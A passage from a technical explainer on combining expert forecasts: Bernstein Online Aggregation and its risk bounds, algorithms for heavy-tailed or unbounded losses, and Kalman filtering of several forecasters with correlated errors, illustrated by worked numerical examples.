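Real forecasts rarely come from independent rounds. Today's temperature says a lot about tomorrow's, so a single "expected loss in a new round" doesn't describe the problem well. Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, measures the learner by its *cumulative predictive risk* instead:

Σₜ E[ loss in round t | everything observed before round t ].

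For the square loss, each term is the variance of the outcome given the past, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome's conditional mean. If the conditional mean is 21 degrees and the variance is 4, a forecast of 20 has a predictive risk of 4 + 1 = 5. Its actual loss is 0 if the outcome is 20 and 16 if the outcome is 24. The variance is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels when we compare the learner with an expert.

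This measure equals the ordinary risk times the number of rounds when the rounds are independent and the rules are fixed, and it equals the total loss when nothing is random. Wintenberger prefers it because it covers both cases and gives bounds that hold under any dependence between rounds. The expert's predictive risk depends on the past in the same way as the learner's, so comparing them doesn't require the data to be stationary or their dependence on the past to fade over time.

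### The BOA update

BOA works with the *excess loss*, d(k,t) = ℓ(k,t) − ℓ̂(t), which is the instantaneous regret with the opposite sign. With the gradient trick, it is the slope of the loss at the combined forecast times the distance from that forecast to the expert's:

d(k,t) = ℓ′(ŷ(t)) (x(k,t) − ŷ(t)).

In each round:

1. The learner combines the forecasts with the weights p(k,t) and sees the outcome.
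2. It computes every expert's excess loss d(k,t).
3. It turns the excess loss into the surrogate ηd(k,t)(1 + ηd(k,t)).
4. It multiplies each weight by exp(−surrogate) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

This is exponential weights with an extra factor of 1 + ηd, which adds a penalty of η²d² whether the expert did better or worse than the learner.

On the first day of the three-day temperature example, the experts forecast 20, 23 and 18, the combined forecast was 20.33 and the outcome was 21. With the gradient trick and η = 0.1, the two updates are:

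| Expert | Excess loss d | ηd | Surrogate | New weight, exponential weights | New weight, BOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.307 | 0.332 |
| B | −3.56 | −0.356 | −0.229 | 0.458 | 0.437 |
| C | 3.11 | 0.311 | 0.408 | 0.235 | 0.231 |

B still gains the most, but less than before. A was closest to the combined forecast, so it has almost no penalty and ends up with more weight than under exponential weights.

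The differences between BOA and exponential weights add up over time. Suppose one expert's loss always matches the learner's, while another's alternates between 0.3 above and 0.3 below it. Under exponential weights, the ratio of the second expert's weight to the first's returns to its starting value after every second round. BOA with η = 0.5 multiplies that ratio by exp(−2.25), or about 0.11, over 100 rounds.

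Audibert earlier studied an algorithm with a similar penalty, based on the squared difference between each expert's loss and that of a randomly drawn predictor. The algorithm's main guarantee was for the expected risk. BOA compares each expert with the learner's own mixture and needs no random draws.

### One inequality, used twice

The analysis relies on the inequality behind Prod, ln(1 + X) ≥ X − X² for X ≥ −1/2. If we exponentiate both sides and take expectations, we get

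E[exp(X − X²)] ≤ 1 + E[X] ≤ exp(E[X]).

Wintenberger states a version of this for martingales, which are running totals whose next step has mean zero given the past. The classical Bernstein inequality limits a martingale's fluctuations using the variances of its steps, which the learner doesn't know. Wintenberger's *empirical* Bernstein inequality instead uses the squares of the steps, which the learner can observe. Both applications below require η|d(k,t)| to be at most 1/2.

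**Regret.** Hold the outcome fixed and draw an expert at random with the current weights. Then X = −ηd has mean zero, and the inequality shows that the total weight before rescaling never rises. This leads to the same bound as for ML-Prod:

R(k,T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηS(k),

where S(k) is again the sum of the squared instantaneous regrets.

**Risk.** Now hold the expert fixed and treat the next outcome as random, given the past. Let X = ηd. Multiplying the inequality over the rounds gives a nonnegative variable with a mean of at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

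Σₜ E[r(k,t) | past] ≤ R(k,T) + ηS(k) + ln(1/δ)/η.

Adding the two results, we find that the learner's cumulative predictive risk exceeds that of expert k by at most

**(ln K + ln(1/δ))/η + 2ηS(k)**.

Both steps produce the same sum of squares. Converting regret into risk adds ηS(k) anyway, so Wintenberger included the squares in BOA's weights.

For example, with ten experts, η = 0.36 and S(k) = 20, the bound on the excess predictive risk is 29.1 with 95% probability, about twice the regret bound of 13.6. The learner has to fix η in advance here because the value that looks best in hindsight depends on the outcomes, so the probability argument wouldn't apply to it.

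### How curvature cancels the squares

The squares could still add up to something of order T. For a fast rate, the loss has to be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola:

ℓ(x) ≥ ℓ(ŷ) + ℓ′(ŷ)(x − ŷ) + (μ/2)(x − ŷ)².

For the square loss, this is an equality with μ = 2. Suppose also that the slope of the loss never exceeds G in size. The argument is short for the gradient version of BOA:

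1. The slope term in the inequality is d(k,t), so the learner's loss minus expert k's is at most −d(k,t) − (μ/2)(x(k,t) − ŷ(t))². Curvature gives the learner a bonus that grows with its distance from the expert.
2. The penalty grows with the same distance, since d(k,t)² is at most G²(x(k,t) − ŷ(t))².
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the observed squares is at most e − 1 times the sum of their conditional expectations, plus a term proportional to ln(1/δ).
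4. If η is at most μ/(4(e − 1)G²), the expected bonus covers the whole penalty of 2ηS(k), apart from that last term.

What remains is a constant divided by η. Wintenberger's own proof takes a longer route and requires a learning rate four times smaller, with 1/η at least 16(e − 1)G²/μ. For independent rounds, the excess risk of the averaged rule is then at most

**(2 ln K + 3 ln(1/δ)) / (η(T+1))**

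with probability at least 1 − 2δ. (Wintenberger's introduction gives the probability as 1 − δ, but the theorem has 1 − 2δ.) This was the first proof that an online method reaches the optimal order with high probability. Earlier methods that did so needed the whole data set at once and, in most cases, a numerical optimisation to find the weights. BOA only needs K simple updates per round.

The gradient trick is essential here. Suppose that in the coin example B has nearly all the weight, so the combined forecast is close to −1. When the outcome is −1, the slope is almost zero and the weights hardly change. When the outcome is +1, the slope is about −4 and A's excess loss is about −8, so A's weight rises sharply. The forecast therefore moves back towards 0, where the risk is about half that of either expert. With plain losses, A would have the larger squared excess loss once B had most of the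 weight, so the penalty would only help B keep it.

Curvature doesn't help in the same way against the best convex combination, because the penalty then includes the spread of the experts around their average, which the bonus doesn't offset. The excess risk is of order √(ln K / T), which is optimal for large pools. This bound also holds for dependent data. Wintenberger points out that exponential weights can achieve similar results for this comparator without the squared term.

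Other second-order algorithms can also reach the fast rate. Wintenberger notes that the argument extends, with different constants, to methods such as Adapt-ML-Prod and Squint if the learner gives them the linearised losses.

### A simpler correction with smaller constants

Van der Hoeven and colleagues keep ordinary exponential weights and change only the losses. They score each expert by the loss at the midpoint between its forecast and the learner's. If the learner is off by 0.2 and an expert by 0.6 in the same direction, their average square loss is 0.20, but the loss at the midpoint is 0.16. For any bounded exp-concave loss, this gap is at least a constant times the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's losses. A small regret on the midpoint losses therefore implies a small regret on the real losses with an extra negative squared term, which offsets the error added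 when converting regret to risk.

Let the loss be α-exp-concave and m the largest difference between the learner's loss and an expert's. The excess risk is then at most

[ (2/α) ln K + 8 max{1/α, m} ln(1/δ) ] / T

with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike the proof for BOA, this one doesn't limit the slope of the loss.

The next table gives the bounds on excess risk that hold with 95% probability for ten experts under square loss, with all forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1.

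| Method | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 | T = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 0.090 | 0.0086 | 0.00086 |
| BOA | 0.86 | 0.0086 | 0.000086 |
| Exponential weights on midpoint losses | 0.057 | 0.00057 | 0.0000057 |

BOA's bound becomes as small as the one for exponential weights only after about 100,000 rounds, because 1/η must be at least 55. The midpoint bound is about 15 times smaller than BOA's. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which method has the lower risk on a particular data set.

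Two other works reach similar rates. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, gives one method that uses only exponential weights and has a nearly optimal rate, and another that reaches the optimal rate if the slope of the loss is bounded. Both bounds improve, in a certain sense, when many experts are good. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) also uses negative squared terms. With these terms, the bound on the excess risk becomes negative with high probability if the forecasts vary enough, so the learner can stop collecting data early.

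### One learning rate per expert

The fixed version of BOA requires the learner to know μ and G. The adaptive version gives each expert its own learning rate, as MLpol does, and also estimates the range of each expert's excess losses:

1. E(k,t) is the largest |d(k,s)| so far, rounded up to a power of two and then doubled.
2. The learning rate is η(k,t) = min{ 1/E(k,t), √( ln K / (d(k,1)² + … + d(k,t)²) ) }.
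3. The expert's score L(k,t) increases by half of d(k,t)(1 + η(k,t−1)d(k,t)). If η(k,t−1)d(k,t) was above 1/2, the score increases by a further E(k,t)/2.
4. The next weight is proportional to η(k,t) exp(−η(k,t)L(k,t)).

The last part of step 3 penalises an expert whose loss was larger than the old learning rate allowed for.

Changing the rates adds a term to the bound, as it does for Adapt-ML-Prod. This term depends on

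B = ln(1 + ½ ln T + ln E + c ln 2),

where E is an upper limit on the ranges and 2^(−c) a lower limit. With E = 1 and c = 10, B is 2.43 after 1,000 rounds and 2.70 after a million. The constants matter more than this growth. The ln K term in the bound on excess risk has a coefficient of 668G²/μ, compared with about 55G²/μ for the fixed version at its largest permitted learning rate.

Wintenberger (2024), in *Stochastic online convex optimization. Application to probabilistic time series forecasting*, calls tuning each expert's range separately "flawed" and instead uses one range estimate for the whole pool. This casts doubt on the published guarantee for the adaptive version, but not on the one for the fixed version, which doesn't use range estimates.

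The 2024 paper also introduces a *scale-free* BOA, whose weights stay the same if all losses are multiplied by a constant. Its learning rate has no range estimate:

η(k,t) = 1/√( 2.2 (d(k,1)² + … + d(k,t)²) ).

### When only the expected loss is curved

The cancellation argument compares expected bonuses with expected penalties, so the individual losses don't need to be curved. Wintenberger makes this precise with *stochastic exp-concavity*. Let g be the slope of the loss at the learner's forecast ŷ, and x any other forecast. The condition is that for some α above zero,

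E[ℓ(ŷ)] − E[ℓ(x)] ≤ E[g](ŷ − x) − (α/2) E[g²](ŷ − x)²,

where all expectations are conditional on the past. With α = 0, this only says that the expected loss is convex. A positive α means that the expected loss has enough curvature for the size of its slopes.

For the square loss, the condition holds with α = 1/(2(v + D²)), where v is the variance of the outcome given the past and all forecasts lie within D of the outcome's conditional mean. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 degrees and D is 3 degrees, α is 1/26. With forecasts bounded this way, the condition requires only a finite variance, so it can hold for normally distributed outcomes. Ordinary exp-concavity fails for these outcomes because it depends on the largest possible miss, which has no upper limit.

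The pinball loss for quantile forecasts is another example. Averaging over a continuous distribution of outcomes smooths its kink, and the curvature of the expected loss equals the outcome's probability density at the forecast. Wintenberger considers this kind of curvature likely for electricity loads and uses BOA to forecast their quantiles.

Under this condition and a limit on how often very large slopes occur, the scale-free version's excess predictive risk against the best expert grows only like (ln ln T)². The guarantee holds for all values of T at once, so the forecaster can check the results at any time. But the bound's main term is also proportional to (K + 1)²/α, and with ten experts (K + 1)² is 121, compared with 2.3 for ln K. Wintenberger leaves open whether one algorithm can be optimal both for arbitrary sequences and for random data without a known bound.

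In simulations with 100 experts, one expert had a growing negative bias and the other 99 had a growing positive bias, with random noise added to each forecast. At a moderate noise level, scale-free BOA and Squint each had about half the total loss of the original BOA. Scale-free BOA's total loss was 16% lower than Squint's at ten times the moderate noise level, and 24% higher at a tenth of the moderate level. Squint had an advantage in all these tests because it was given the largest deviation in advance.

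### Forecasting a whole distribution

The 2024 results also apply to experts who forecast a probability distribution. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the actual outcome. Under this loss, a forecast's predictive risk exceeds that of the true conditional distribution by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Bounding the cumulative predictive risk therefore bounds the forecasts' total divergence from the true distributions over time.

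Wintenberger uses two layers. In the first, each expert is a time-series model, such as one that predicts the mean from the last p outcomes. The *Online Newton Step* algorithm updates each model's parameters after every round, using gradients scaled by the accumulated products of past gradients. In the second, BOA combines models with different values of p. With high probability, the total divergence exceeds that of the best model with fixed parameters by a term of order p ln T. This resembles the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty for each parameter is also proportional to ln T, but the forecaster doesn't have to refit every model after each outcome.

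Forecasting the variance is harder. For a normal distribution with a known mean and a forecast variance s, the logarithmic score is convex in s only if s is at most twice the squared deviation of the outcome from its mean, so convexity fails whenever the outcome is close to the mean. But the expected score is convex as long as s is at most twice the true variance. The theory therefore requires all the variances to be within a factor of two of each other, which Wintenberger calls the main restriction of the approach. A forecaster can cover a wider range by mixing several normal distributions.

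Financial volatility can change by much more than a factor of two. Wintenberger nevertheless tried the method on the S&P 500 index in 2020, with one constant-variance model and five models whose variance depends on recent squared returns. The constant-variance model's 90% intervals barely changed after a training period, even during the March crash, and its final weight in BOA was 0.01. The model that used the last three squared returns received the largest weight, 0.37. Wintenberger judged the combined intervals to be better calibrated than those of the individual models, but showed the combined intervals only in a chart and didn't report how many outcomes fell inside them.

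## What happens when the outcomes have no known bound?

Most of the guarantees so far require the learner to know in advance how large a loss can be, but for some quantities nobody knows this. Electricity prices and returns on financial assets, two examples from *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, are usually moderate but occasionally extreme.

### Where the proofs break

The proofs for Prod, ML-Prod, Squint and BOA all use the inequality ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x ≥ −1/2, so they require the learning rate η times the instantaneous regret to be at least −1/2. Suppose ML-Prod has a learning rate of 0.5, which meets this condition for losses between 0 and 1. If an expert's loss exceeds the learner's by 2, the update multiplies its weight by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the weight stays at zero from then on. If the difference is 3, the weight becomes negative.

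A smaller learning rate prevents this but can weaken the regret bound. When losses can be as large as M, Prod needs η ≤ 1/(2M), and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that its regret is then at most the larger of 2√(Q ln K) and 4M ln K, where Q is the best expert's sum of squared losses. The second quantity is called a *range term* because it depends on the largest loss. Suppose the best of ten experts loses 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and another expert loses 50 in a single round. The first quantity is then 9.6, but the range term is 460.

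Exponential weights never turn negative, but one extreme outcome can still put most of the weight on the worse expert. Suppose expert A always forecasts 0 and expert B always forecasts 1. The first outcome is 50, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, and the next 1,000 outcomes are all 0. A learner who expects forecasts to be within D = 1 of the outcome uses η = 1/2 under the square loss. After the first round, B's total loss is 99 lower than A's, so B has practically all the weight, and the two totals are not equal until 99 rounds later. The learner's final regret against A is 48, although the bound for D = 1 is at most 1.4.

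Knowing the true range doesn't help here. With D = 50, η is 1/5,000 and the weights hardly move, so the regret after the same 1,001 rounds is 181. The bound of 3,466 holds but is too loose to be useful.

### Learning the range along the way

The simplest fix is to apply the doubling trick to the range. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues take the range to be the largest loss so far, rounded up to a power of two, and restart Prod whenever it increases. Each range is at least twice the previous one, so the earlier ranges add up to no more than the last. Restarting therefore increases the regret bound by only a constant factor. If the learner knows a limit Q on the sum of squares, the regret is at most 2√(Q ln K) + 12M(1 + ln K).

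They also found a way to run exponential weights without restarts. The learning rate follows the variance of the losses, as before, but never exceeds 1/E, where E is the current estimate of the range. A loss outside that range adds at most the new range to the bound, and these additions also form a geometric series. With ten experts, the part of the bound that depends on the range rises from 5.1 to 15.2 times the true range. AdaHedge, from *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), also needs no range and no restarts. Shifting or rescaling all the losses doesn't change its weights.

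If the learner uses a single range for the whole pool, one expert with extreme forecasts slows down learning about all the others. Estimating a separate range for each expert, as adaptive BOA does, reduces this problem. It helps less when the outcome itself is extreme, because every expert then has a large loss. Mhammedi, Koolen and van Erven (2019) also point out in *Lipschitz Adaptivity with Multiple Learning Rates in Online Learning* that BOA's bound depends on an initial guess of the range and can be arbitrarily large if the guess is on the wrong scale.

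Mhammedi and colleagues removed the guess from Squint in two steps:

1. If a round contains a regret larger than any before, the learner shrinks that round's losses until they fit the old range. If the largest regret so far was 2 and the new one is 10, it divides the losses by five. Over the whole game, this changes the regret by no more than the largest regret in any single round.
2. The learner restarts only when the range has grown by a factor larger than roughly the number of rounds so far. After the first few rounds, this rarely happens on most data.

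The main term grows by a factor of at most √2, but the range term remains. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, that term can exceed 60 times the largest regret in a round.

### When the range term dominates

Researchers usually call the range term "lower-order" because for bounded losses it stays constant while the main term grows with T. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* shows that this name can be wrong for heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are rare but very large. It assumes only that each expert's squared loss has a conditional expectation of at most θ.

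A loss that equals √n with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero has a mean square of 1 for any n. Among n independent such losses, the largest is √n with a probability of about 63%. K experts produce KT losses over T rounds, so if we set n = KT, the largest loss is on average about 0.63√(KT). For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, this is 63, while √(θT ln K) is 48 with θ = 1. With 100 experts, the figures are 200 and 68. More rounds don't change the ratio, because both quantities grow like √T.

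The algorithms themselves have this weakness, not just the proofs. Suppose one of ten experts always loses 0, and the others lose 1 in every round plus a rare spike of up to 100. To allow for the spikes, the learner runs exponential weights with η = 1/100. Its total loss is at least the total mix loss, which is −100 times the logarithm of the average of exp(−L(k,T)/100) over the experts. After 1,000 rounds, only the good expert contributes noticeably to this average, so the regret is at least about 100 ln 10 ≈ 230. With η = 1, the learner would have moved almost all its weight to the good expert within a few rounds. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* sketches a similar argument for most existing algorithms of this type.

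### Ignoring extreme regrets

The remedy in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* is to leave extreme values out of the update. Each expert has its own learning rate,

η(k,t) = √( ln(KT) / max{V(t), S(k,t)} ),

where S(k,t) and V(t) are the sums of squared regrets and of variances from the second-order bounds, up to and including round t. If |r(k,t)| is larger than 1/η(k,t), the algorithm enters zero for that expert. Otherwise it enters the regret as usual.

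For example, suppose there are ten experts and 1,000 rounds, and the squared regrets against one expert add up to 30, which is more than V. A new regret of 1.5 counts in full. A new regret of 20 raises the sum to 430 and the limit 1/η to 6.8, which is still below 20, so the algorithm ignores it.

Ignoring a regret r adds |r| to the bound, but the algorithm does this only when η|r| is above 1, so |r| is less than ηr². The proof already accounts for terms of that size, so the bound needs no term for the range. The expected regret is of order √(θT ln(KT)), and the algorithm requires T as an input but not θ or the range. A second version improves this to √(θT ln K), but lacks the smaller bound for data in which one expert is clearly best.

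The advantage depends on the size of the problem. With θ = 1, ten experts and 1,000 rounds of the rare losses described above, the published constants give a bound of about 1,290 for the first version, compared with about 1,150 for the older bound for exponential weights with an estimated range. With 1,000 experts and 100,000 rounds, the first version's bound is 17,500 and the older bound is 216,000.

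In simulations with 15 to 135 experts and heavy-tailed losses, the clipping algorithms had considerably lower regret than Squint, AdaHedge and exponential weights, even though Squint and exponential weights were given the largest loss in advance. When the spikes in the losses were small, all the algorithms performed similarly except Squint, which did worse.

The method has a flaw that appears when the tails are even heavier. An ignored regret still counts in the sum of squares, so in the example above, the regret of 20 reduces that expert's learning rate by about three quarters. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* studies losses for which only the mean of |loss|^(1+ε) is at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1. The variance may then be infinite. The best possible order of regret is

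(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) (ln K)^(ε/(1+ε)),

which is √(θT ln K) for ε = 1 and grows like T^(2/3) for ε = 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the 2025 algorithms can be worse than this by a factor of about K^(1/6), apart from logarithms.

The solution is to add min{r²/s, |r|} to an expert's scale s, instead of adding r² to a sum of squares. Small regrets still count quadratically, but a large one adds no more than its own size. The resulting algorithm achieves regret of the best order without knowing ε, θ or T. In a simulation designed to expose the flaw, with ε = 1/2 and 16 to 512 experts, the regret of the 2025 algorithms rose with the number of experts. The new algorithms had lower regret and no comparable rise.

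### Square loss with heavy-tailed outcomes

For the square loss, a finite mean square of the *loss* requires a finite fourth moment of the outcome. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* has a separate theorem that needs only a second moment. It assumes that all forecasts lie between −Y and Y, and that the outcome's squared value has a conditional expectation of at most σ. The expected regret is then of order

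**(Y² + σ) ln(KT)**.

The introduction gives ln K, but the theorem has ln(KT). The usual bound, 2D² ln K, can be far larger. If the outcome is ±√T with probability 1/T and otherwise zero, σ is 1, but the expected largest squared error grows in proportion to T.

The algorithm is the clipping method with a different loss for each expert:

x(k,t)(ŷ(t) − y(t)) + ½(x(k,t) − y(t))².

This substitute loss is the average of the gradient-trick loss and the ordinary square loss. Because the square loss is curved, the learner's real regret in a round is at most its regret on the substitute loss minus two terms. One is half the squared distance between the combined forecast and expert k's, and the other is an eighth of the spread of all the forecasts. The squared substitute regrets are, in expectation, at most a multiple of (Y² + σ) times the same distances. The two subtracted terms can therefore offset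 the part of the bound that grows, much as in the analysis of BOA, and the outcome matters only through its mean square.

The constant in the proof is large, at 121(104Y² + 48σ). When Y = σ = 1, no learner's expected regret can exceed 8 per round, and with ten experts the theorem gives a tighter bound than this only after about 29,000 rounds.

### A range that grows with the errors

Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2025), in *Online Algorithm for Aggregating Experts' Predictions with Unbounded Quadratic Loss*, make no assumptions about the size or the distribution of forecasts and outcomes. Forecasts can be numbers, vectors or whole probability densities. The algorithm is ordinary exponential weights with a weighted average forecast and a learning rate of 1/(2B²), where B changes as follows:

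1. Before forecasting, the learner raises B, if necessary, to the largest distance between any two experts' current forecasts.
2. After the outcome, if some expert's error is larger than B, the learner sets B to √2 times the largest error in that round.

The proof replaces an extreme outcome with the nearest point that lies within B of every forecast. For this substitute outcome, the square loss is exp-concave at the current learning rate, so the learner's loss is at most the mix loss. The real outcome adds no more than the increase in B², and over all rounds these increases add up to at most the final B². The regret is therefore at most (2 ln K + 1)B², which is no more than

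**4(2 ln K + 1) × the largest squared error of any expert**.

For ten experts, the factor is 22.4, compared with 4.6 when the learner knows the largest error in advance. Korotin and colleagues report no experiments.

| | Clipping algorithm | Growing-range algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Within a fixed limit Y, which the learner needn't know | Any size |
| Outcomes | Random, with a conditional mean square of at most σ | Any sequence |
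| Known in advance | T | Nothing |
| Regret bound | Order (Y² + σ) ln(KT), in expectation | 4(2 ln K + 1) × largest squared error, always |

In the example with the faulty sensor, the growing-range algorithm has B² = 5,000 after the outcome of 50, and a learning rate of 1/10,000, which can never rise again. Its regret after 1,001 rounds is about 190. The clipping algorithm ignores the first round and then moves its weight to A, losing only about 4 in the remaining rounds. Its regret is about −45, because in the first round its forecast of 0.5 was closer to 50 than A's. If the later outcomes had been 1, the first round would have pointed to the right expert, and the clipping algorithm would have lost only about 4 by ignoring it.

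A single absurd forecast also slows the growing-range algorithm permanently, even if the expert who made it has almost no weight. The clipping algorithm's theorem doesn't cover experts whose forecasts can be arbitrarily large. For normally distributed outcomes, which the Kalman filter assumes, the growing-range bound is less of a problem because the largest squared error grows only like ln T if the forecasts are bounded.

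## How does a Kalman filter track a moving mean from several forecasters?

A Kalman filter treats each forecast as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity that moves over time. It keeps a running estimate of that quantity, along with the variance of the estimate's error. Kalman (1960) published the method in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*.

The simplest *state-space model* of this kind has two equations:

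θ(t) = θ(t−1) + w(t)

x(k,t) = θ(t) + v(k,t)

The hidden quantity θ(t) follows a random walk. In each round it moves by the *process noise* w(t), which has mean zero and variance Q. Forecaster k's report x(k,t) differs from θ(t) by the *observation noise* v(k,t), which has mean zero and variance R(k). All the noise terms are independent. In a survey of inflation forecasts, for example, θ(t) could be the underlying inflation rate in quarter t.

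Because the reports are the data, the learner can update the estimate long before the outcome appears. Past outcomes still help the learner estimate each R(k). The same recursion can track the experts' weights if we treat them as the hidden quantity.

### Predict and update

Suppose that after the last round the learner's estimate is μ, with error variance P. A new round has two steps.

In the **predict** step, the estimate stays at μ because the random walk is as likely to go up as down. The error variance rises from P to P + Q because θ has moved by an unknown amount.

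**Update.** A report x arrives with variance R, and the learner takes a weighted average of the prediction and the report, (1 − a)μ + ax. The weights sum to one because, as *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) explains, combining two equal estimates should give the same value back. The two errors are independent, so the average has an error variance of

(1 − a)²(P + Q) + a²R.

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the *Kalman gain*:

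**a = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)**.

The new estimate is μ + a(x − μ), so the gain is the share of the surprise, x − μ, that the learner adds to the old estimate. If we put this value of a back into the variance formula, we get

1 / (new variance) = 1/(P + Q) + 1/R.

The *precision* of a source is the inverse of its variance. When sources are combined, their precisions add, and each source's weight is proportional to its precision. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the update step this way, treating the prediction as another source.

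Meinhold and Singpurwalla (1983), in *Understanding the Kalman Filter*, derive the same formulas from Bayes' theorem. The prediction is a normal prior distribution for θ, and the report supplies a normal likelihood. Multiplying the two adds their exponents, which are both quadratic in θ, so the result is another normal distribution, whose precision is the sum of the prior's and the likelihood's. They also point out that the gain is the slope we would get by regressing θ on the surprise.

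Suppose the last estimate was 10 with variance 2, and Q is 0.5. Two forecasters report 12 and 9, with error variances of 1 and 4.

| Source | Value | Variance | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.242 |
| First forecaster | 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.606 |
| Second forecaster | 9 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.152 |
| New estimate | 11.06 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 1 |

The learner can also process the reports one at a time, and their order doesn't affect the final estimate or variance. The first report has a gain of 2.5/3.5 = 0.714, which moves the estimate to 11.43 and reduces the variance to 0.714. The second has a gain of 0.714/4.714 = 0.152, which moves the estimate down to 11.06 and reduces the variance to 0.61.

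A third route is to combine the forecasters' reports first, using the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the earlier example of two independent experts. The combined report is 11.4 with variance 0.8. The filter therefore adds only a memory of earlier rounds to the usual weighted average.

### The steady gain

If Q and the R(k) stay the same, the gain soon settles down. Write R for the variance of the combined report and P for the *predicted* variance, after Q has been added. The update reduces P to PR/(P + R), and the next prediction adds Q again. In a steady state this brings us back to P:

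P = PR/(P + R) + Q.

Multiplying both sides by P + R and cancelling PR gives

**P² − QP − QR = 0**, so P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2.

With Q = 0.5 and R = 1, the square root is 1.5, so P = 1 and the gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The new estimate is halfway between the old estimate and the latest report. The latest report has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. This is *exponential smoothing*, a forecasting rule that many people use without an underlying model.

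The steady gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. Meinhold and Singpurwalla use Q = 1 and R = 2 and also get a gain of one half. With Q = 1 and R = 25, QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* calculates a gain of 0.181, so each report has 82% of the weight of the one after it. In the example with two forecasters, R is 0.8 and the steady gain is 0.54. The variance after each update falls from 0.61 to 0.46, then to 0.44, and settles at 0.43.

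According to the QuantEcon lecture, Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that people forecast their income by exponential smoothing, because it seemed a plausible way to use past income. In 1960 John Muth asked what kind of income would make this rule optimal, and found that it was a random walk plus independent noise.

When Q is zero, the hidden quantity never moves and the gain keeps falling. If the learner starts with no information, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the estimate is the average of all reports. When Q is much larger than R, the gain is close to one and the estimate depends almost entirely on the latest reports.

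A fixed gain is a poor choice if the quantity changes little for years and then becomes volatile. In *Martingale unobserved component models*, Shephard (2013) lets the ratio of Q to R change over time and runs 1,000 or more Kalman filters in parallel, favoring those that best explain the data. He applies the method to inflation.

### When is the filter optimal?

*The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (Nash, 2019) gives the standard result that the filter's estimate has the smallest error variance of any estimate when the noise is Gaussian, and of any linear unbiased estimate when it is not. Linear unbiased estimates are weighted averages with weights fixed in advance. Both claims assume that the model is right, including the values of Q and R.

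When a source is occasionally far off, a nonlinear estimate can be much more accurate than the filter's linear one, although *State Estimation* says that nonlinear averages of two estimates usually have no practical meaning. Suppose a forecaster is exactly right 99% of the time and otherwise misses by 10 in either direction, so that its error variance is 1. If the prediction also has a variance of 1, the filter weights the report and the prediction equally, and the new variance is 0.5. A learner who accepts the report unless it is more than 5 away from the prediction would have an error variance of about 0.01.

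A combined estimate that is optimal on average can still be less accurate than one of its inputs in a given case. *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) combines two unbiased estimates with variances of 400 and 100. The combined estimate has a variance of 80, but it is closer to the truth than the noisier estimate only about three times in four.

The calculated variance depends on Q and R but not on the reports. If the two forecasters in the example had reported 30 and −20, the variance would still be 0.61. The learner therefore has to check the model separately, for example by comparing the squared surprises with their expected size, P + R. If the squared surprises are much larger than this on average, at least one of the assumed variances is too small.

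The random walk may also be the wrong model of movement. If the hidden quantity rises by exactly 1 each round and the gain is one half, the estimate settles 1 below the true value. The usual solution is to add the slope to the hidden state, so that the filter estimates the level and slope together. Meinhold and Singpurwalla describe a quality-control model of this type, with one hidden value for the defect rate and another for its drift.

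### Correlated errors

The most serious problem with several forecasters is the assumption that their errors are independent. Forecasters read the same news and use similar models. Suppose each of K forecasters has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, divided by K²:

**(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K**.

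As K grows, the variance of the average falls toward ρ instead of zero. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.6 for five forecasters and 0.525 for 20. A filter that assumes independence would use 1/20 = 0.05 for the 20 forecasters.

This mistake affects the estimate as well as its stated accuracy. If Q is 0.5 and the shared errors are new in each round, the steady state with 20 forecasters is:

| Assumption about errors | Gain | Calculated variance | Actual variance |
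|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With the wrong assumption, the learner gives almost no weight to past rounds and follows each round's shared error. Adding forecasters can then make the estimate worse. The actual variance falls from 0.50 with one forecaster to 0.40 with four, then rises to 0.45 with 20 and back towards 0.50 as the number of forecasters grows.

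Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured this correlation in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that has had about 40 participants since 1990. They drew random groups of different sizes from the surveys between 1968 and 2023, averaged each group's forecasts and calculated the mean squared error. The correlation that fits the results is between 0.80 and 0.84 for economic growth, depending on how far ahead the forecast looks, and between 0.58 and 0.65 for inflation. For forecasts one quarter ahead:

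| Forecasters averaged | Growth: error relative to one forecaster | Inflation: error relative to one forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

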